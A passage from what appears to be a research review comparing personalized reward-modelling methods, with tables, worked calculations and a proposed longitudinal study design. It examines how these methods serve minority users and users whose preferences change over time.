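| ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate models | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Shared model | 88% | 68% | 86% |

According to the abstract, differences between methods can reach 36% when users strongly disagree. This matches the 36-point gap between the shared model and the ID method on P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposing tastes. Retrieval did slightly worse than both.

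The paper also attributes an improvement of up to 6% over separate models to learning from other users. The shared model led by 6 points on TL;DR and P-SOUPS and by 2 on PersonalLLM, but only with plenty of data. With 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while the separate models scored 74%. A developer with few comparisons therefore shouldn't assume that sharing will help, even though it is supposed to help most when data is scarce.

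On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, most methods did worse than the general reward model they could have started with. The majority vote matches each of these annotators at least 81% of the time, but the pooled model was only 64% accurate. So most of its errors came from failing to learn what the annotators agreed on, which personalization can't fix.

The reward models were based on Llama-2-7B, released in 2023. Dong and colleagues attribute retrieval's poor results to the size of the language model, and a current model might do much better with examples in its prompt. The two datasets with large gains are also synthetic.

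### What happened to the minority user

PersonalLLM has one clear minority user, User 8, whom the majority vote matches only 33% of the time. The table gives results for individual users. These results are closest to the averages for 10,000 training samples.

| Method | Average of eight users | User 8 | Lowest user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62% | 40% | 40% | 32 points |
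| Retrieval | 49% | 60% | 33% | 29 points |
| Pooled model | 72% | 35% | 35% | 51 points |
| ID in the prompt | 73% | 36% | 36% | 49 points |
| Separate models | 81% | 71% | 71% | 18 points |
| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% | 38 points |
| Shared model | 84% | 57% | 57% | 38 points |

Pooled training raised average accuracy by 10 points but lowered accuracy for User 8 to below chance. A separate model raised accuracy for User 8 to 71%.

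Moving from separate models to the shared model raised average accuracy again, from 81% to 84%, but User 8 lost 14 points. Six users gained 3 to 15 points, and one other user lost 3. A developer would therefore pick the shared model to maximize average accuracy, but separate models to maximize worst-group accuracy.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the shared model is fair to minority users. Its summary table gives the model a tick for fairness, but the text says it achieves "only partial success", which fits the numbers better.

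GPO was the most accurate method for User 8, at 81%, but it fell below chance for two other users. Checking only the known minority would miss these failures. VPL's results matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. Either VPL learned not to use information about the user, or one row of the table is a copy of the other.

These results all concern one simulated user. The experiment shows that a shared model can raise the average while doing worse for a minority, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens with real people.

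### New users and lost abilities

The shared model needs a learned code for every user, so it can't serve someone new without more training. Dong and colleagues tested other methods on new PersonalLLM users who had supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
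| Pooled model, tuned further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Separate models trained on these users' full data reached 85%, so GPO nearly matched them with 30 comparisons. Further tuning made the pooled model slightly worse. GPO's result is impressive, but real people are less consistent than these users, and many of them will provide fewer than 30 comparisons.

The researchers also measured what they call the personalization tax, which is how much a reward model's other abilities decline when it learns personal preferences. They started with a model trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning.

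The loss of abilities seems to come from fine-tuning on these datasets rather than from personalization. After training on P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 10 points on safety, 7 on reasoning and 20 on ordinary chat, while the pooled model lost 22, 26 and 31 points on the same tests. Separate models kept more of their abilities than the pooled model in all twelve comparisons (four tests for each of three datasets), and on TL;DR they lost nothing. Pooling may make the losses worse on P-SOUPS because users with opposing preferences give the model contradictory labels. Developers should therefore run safety tests after any preference training, whether or not it is personalized.

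### Larger groups of minority users

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used more simulated users to test whether minorities fare badly under personalization. On PersonalLLM, they counted the 15% of users with the least widely shared preferences as the minority. On a second dataset, DSP, they gave each user one of five types of preference, three of which were rare.

| Method | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
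|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| VPL | 86.7% | 50.3% | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| GPO | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| Shared model | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

On PersonalLLM, two of the personalized methods did worse for the minority than pooled training. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences still dominate the training loss even when the model can represent rare ones.

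PAFO starts with a shared model and fine-tunes a copy on each minority group. These specialists are much better for their own group but much worse for everyone else. On DSP, the minority specialist scored 82.7% on the minority and 49.4% on the majority. PAFO then trains a single model to imitate, for each comparison, the specialist that matches the user's group. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

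The aim is a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and none loses. PAFO achieved this relative to the shared model on both datasets. The paper emphasizes gains of 18 and 43 points for minorities over pooled training, but most of those gains came from the shared model, and PAFO itself added about 5 points on each dataset.

The differences between methods are much smaller on data from real people. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward-modelling approaches on 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 TL;DR annotators, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits of the users. On PRISM, the pooled model reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for GPO, 64.3% for VPL and 63.0% for the LoRe reward basis.

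The paper's own method also uses a reward basis, but it learns a starting point from which a user's weights can adapt in one step, and it gives more influence to users whose preferences the model predicts badly. It scored 65.3% on PRISM, a small lead that comes partly from a newer underlying reward model. With the older version, which most of the other methods used, it scored 64.9%, only half a point above pooled training.

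Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst-served 10% of PRISM users. It was below chance for every method, and about 38% for theirs. Luck could explain such low scores, because participants had only about six conversations each, half of them used for testing. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model were 65% accurate for all users, the unluckiest tenth would average 37% by chance, the unluckiest fifth 44% and the unluckiest half 53%. The method's actual scores for the worst-served tenth, fifth and half were 38%, 43–44% and 53%.

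That close match depends on assuming ten comparisons per user. With thirty each, luck alone would give the worst tenth about 50%. Still, the calculation shows that choosing the worst users after seeing their scores exaggerates unfairness when each user has little test data. It is better to identify these users using half of each user's test comparisons, then score them on the other half. On TL;DR, each annotator had over 1,800 test comparisons, so the drop that Cai and colleagues found for the hardest annotators is more likely to be real, although the worst tenth there is only four people.

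Groups defined in advance avoid this problem. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM users into groups of very different sizes. Its accuracy was 65.2% averaged over groups and 65.3% averaged over comparisons, so small groups did about as well as large ones on average. An average over groups can still hide a bad result for one group, so *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. The gap was 23 points for VPL, even though its overall accuracy was competitive.

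### Reweighting groups during training

These studies measure reward models that can score a response differently for each user. When one model must answer everyone the same way, fairness depends on how the developer combines the groups' rewards. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts the groups' influence during training.

APPA uses federated training, in which each group keeps its data on its own machines. The central server sends the language model's answers to all the groups. Each group scores them with its own copy of a preference predictor, which reads a few examples from the group's private data, and returns only the scores. The server keeps a running record $h_g$ of how well the model has served each group:

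$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g$$

Here $\bar r_g$ is the group's average reward in the current round, between 0 and 1. A low record gives the group a high weight in the next round:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

With two groups whose records are 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The server then combines the groups' rewards for each answer into one number:

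$$R = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

If the first group gives an answer a reward of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.6, a small increase in the second group's reward raises $R$ about 11 times as much as the same increase in the first group's. The first group still has some influence, but it would have none if the model were trained only on the worst-off group, which is the principle behind MaxMin-RLHF. When all the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

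Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two opinion surveys: GlobalOpinionQA, with countries as the groups, and OpinionQA, with American demographic groups. In one task, the model predicted what share of a group would choose each answer, and in the other, it ranked the answers by popularity. The model was not told which group was asking, so one prediction had to suit them all. The table gives the average and worst-group scores for Llama-3.2-3B, where 1 is a perfect match.

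| Task | SFT | Plain average | Worst group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, shares | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| OpinionQA, shares | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

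In the second row, too, a higher average hides a loss. Training the SFT model on the plain average of the groups' rewards raised the average score from 0.461 to 0.526 but lowered the worst group's score from 0.450 to 0.417. APPA raised both scores.

The headline claim for APPA is an improvement of up to 28% in worst-group alignment over plain averaging. This figure comes from the GlobalOpinionQA ranking task with another model, Gemma-2-2B, where APPA scored 0.461 and plain averaging scored 0.359. The model scored 0.434 before fine-tuning, so averaging made it worse, and that drop accounts for much of the 28%.

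APPA didn't always score highest. On the OpinionQA ranking task, at least one other method gave the worst group a higher score than APPA for each of the three models tested. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the worst group alone gave a higher average than APPA on the OpinionQA shares task (0.823 compared with 0.780).

The study's own fairness index, which measures how evenly the groups score on each question, is harder to interpret. On the GlobalOpinionQA shares task, plain averaging scored exactly 0.0300 below the worst-group rule in six of nine comparisons across models and measures. So many identical gaps are very unlikely to occur by chance, so the groups' scores are safer evidence.

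The targets were also predictions of what each group would answer, made by the same kind of predictor that supplied the training rewards. A high score may therefore partly reflect the model learning the predictor's mistakes. The predictors didn't change during training, so APPA's record tracks how well the model serves fixed opinions. If a group changed its mind, the change would affect APPA only after someone updated the group's data or predictor.

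### How discounting can silence a group

APPA gives more influence to groups that the model serves badly. Discounting can reduce the influence of any group whose data is old, even if its preferences haven't changed.

Suppose one group supplied 20% of a dataset, all of it 40 to 49 steps before the newest data. This could happen if the developer recruited the group for a single early survey. Everyone else answered at a steady rate over 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average weights of the group's comparisons and of everyone else's are

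$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=40}^{49} 0.95^k \approx 0.103, \qquad \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.95^k \approx 0.199.$$

The group's share of the total training weight is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.103}{0.2 \times 0.103 + 0.8 \times 0.199} \approx 11.5\%.$$

Discounting has cut the group's influence almost in half. If everyone else had answered over only the last 50 steps, their data would be newer on average, and the group's share would drop to 6.5%.

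This can change the model's answer. Suppose everyone in the group and 40% of the other users prefer B. B wins 52% of the comparisons, so a model trained on the pooled data favours B. After discounting, B has only 47% of the weight, so the model favours A even though no user's preference has changed.

One remedy is to apply the discount within each group and then rescale the weights so that the group keeps its original 20%. Newer comparisons still count for more than older ones from the same group, but the group doesn't lose influence to others who answered later. The developer could do the same for individual users. But rescaling can't show whether the group's preferences have changed since the survey, so the developer still needs to ask some of its members again.

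Son and colleagues report accuracy for the whole simulated population, which would not reveal this effect. In their main tests, they also assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so no group's data was systematically older.

### Who benefits when preferences change

No study seems to have measured directly how evenly a fine-tuned language model serves different users after their preferences change. A few come close.

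In a separate breakdown of PEARL's results, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy divided PRISM users into three equal groups by how hard their ratings were to predict. With half the users inverted, PEARL's lead over the version that never experimented was 3.9 points for the easiest users, 1.9 for the middle group and almost nothing for the hardest. PEARL reacts to unusually large errors, and users whom the system already predicts badly don't produce them, so the method helped these users least.

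The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues includes real people whose preferences changed. Besides the higher error for unstable participants described earlier, it found that the error rate was 0.11 higher for participants with both unstable answers and an unstable model than for those with only one of the two. But the study doesn't report whether participants with minority views fared worse when their preferences changed.

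*MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, offers a useful template. It scores how much each shopper's behaviour shifts, based on the types of product they choose, their average ratings and how often they try something new. It reports results separately for the quarter who change most, the quarter who change least and everyone in between. The paper suggests that its method may suit people who move steadily in one direction better than those who go back and forth, but it doesn't test this explanation.

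Other researchers assess fairness across a series of decisions. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) argues that when people want incompatible things, a system may be able to satisfy everyone only over several decisions, for instance by favoring each person in turn. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a proportional standard, under which a group that makes up 20% of the people affected should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. The standard allows stated preferences to change between decisions. Neither paper tests a trained model against its proposed definition of fairness.

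### Why the scores can't be ranked

The next table summarizes what researchers measured for each family of methods.

| Method family and study | Whose preferences | Conflict between users | Change over time | Separate results for users or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-data training, Wang and colleagues | Scenarios written by GPT-4o | Yes | No | By side of the conflict |
| Value profiles and adapters, Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Real profiles, responses rated by a model | Yes | No | By the user's top value |
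| Separate and shared reward models, Dong and colleagues | Two simulated datasets, one real | Yes | No | For eight simulated users |
| Shared model trained on specialists, Zhao and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes | No | Majority and minority |
| Reward basis, Cai and colleagues | Real people | Yes | No | Worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users |
| Group reweighting, Srewa and colleagues | Predicted survey answers | Yes | No | For each group |
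| Discounting, Son and colleagues | Simulated populations | Not measured | Simulated | No |
| Training on follow-up messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues | Simulated users in the reversal test | One user at a time | Simulated | One user at a time |
| Jury over a fixed basis, Freedman | Simulated people | Yes | Simulated, between centuries | By century |
| Separate preference learner, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | Real ratings | Yes | Simulated, by inverting ratings | By how predictable the user was |
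| Individual and pooled models of kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues | Real people | Yes | Real | By stability |

Ranking these studies' scores would not show which method is best, because some of the scores are different kinds of quantities. Dong and colleagues count correctly predicted choices, Srewa and colleagues measure how closely two sets of percentages match, and Kleine Buening and colleagues count wins over an untrained model.

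Even on the same scale, the highest achievable score can differ depending on how consistent the users are. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are consistent enough to make a score of 86% possible, but real chatbot users may be too inconsistent for any method to reach it.

The same method can give opposite results on the same dataset. On PersonalLLM, GPO was the best method for the minority user in Dong and colleagues' results, at 81%, but the worst for minority users in Zhao and colleagues' results, at 34%. Zhao and colleagues built a different population from the dataset and defined the minority differently.

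The underlying language model matters too. On TL;DR, Cai and colleagues' pooled model scored 68%, the same as Dong and colleagues' best personalized result, but Cai and colleagues used a newer base model and 40 annotators instead of five. Personalization added 4 points within Dong and colleagues' paper, a gain that comparing the two papers would hide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model usually matched or beat an older one with 8 billion. Whether a description of the user helped also depended on the base model.

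The safest comparisons are therefore between methods tested in the same study, with the same users and base model. No study in the table compares paired-data training, personal reward models, discounting and later updating in that way.

### A test of fairness under change

Such a test would follow the same people for several months. In each monthly session, participants would compare chatbot responses. The researchers would repeat some questions within and across sessions to tell real changes in preference from inconsistency. When someone's preference seemed to have changed, the researchers would ask whether the model should follow the new one.

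The researchers would then sort people into four groups, by whether they usually agreed with the majority in the first session and whether their preferences later changed. They should group people using only the repeated questions and measure accuracy on different ones. Otherwise the same lucky or careless answers could affect both the grouping and the score.

Every method would start from the same base model, learn from the same sessions, and predict the next session's choices. The comparison should include a pooled model, a discounted model, a shared model with personal codes, a reward basis with updated user weights, and a current language model with a preference description in its prompt. A paired-trained model could receive the same description. The researchers would also need to know the highest accuracy possible for each group.

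All four results should appear in the report, because even the four measures defined above can miss a loss. Here is an invented example in which a developer adds discounting to a shared model:

| Group | Share of users | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, unchanged | 68% | 78% | 77% |
| Majority, changed | 17% | 60% | 72% |
| Minority, unchanged | 12% | 66% | 58% |
| Minority, changed | 3% | 52% | 53% |

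Average accuracy rises from 72.7% to 73.2%, worst-group accuracy from 52% to 53%, and accuracy after a change from 59% to 69%. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 24. All four measures improve, but minority users whose preferences stayed the same lose 8 points of accuracy. They could lose this much if they answer rarely, because most of the evidence about them would then be old.

The smallest group determines how many people the test needs. Suppose each person supplies 60 test comparisons and a method's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 75 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4 points. If only 3% of users belong to the changed minority, a random sample would need 2,500 participants to include 75 of them. It would be cheaper to screen a large sample with a short first session and then invite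 a larger share of the people with uncommon preferences to continue.

Researchers could run a smaller version now with the data that Keswani and colleagues have released. All 404 participants judged the same six repeated comparisons, which is enough for a rough estimate of who disagreed with the majority. Researchers could train pooled, individual and discounted models on the early sessions and check how well each predicts the later choices of all four groups. The results would concern kidney patients rather than chatbots and cover only about two weeks, but the changes in preference would come from the participants themselves.
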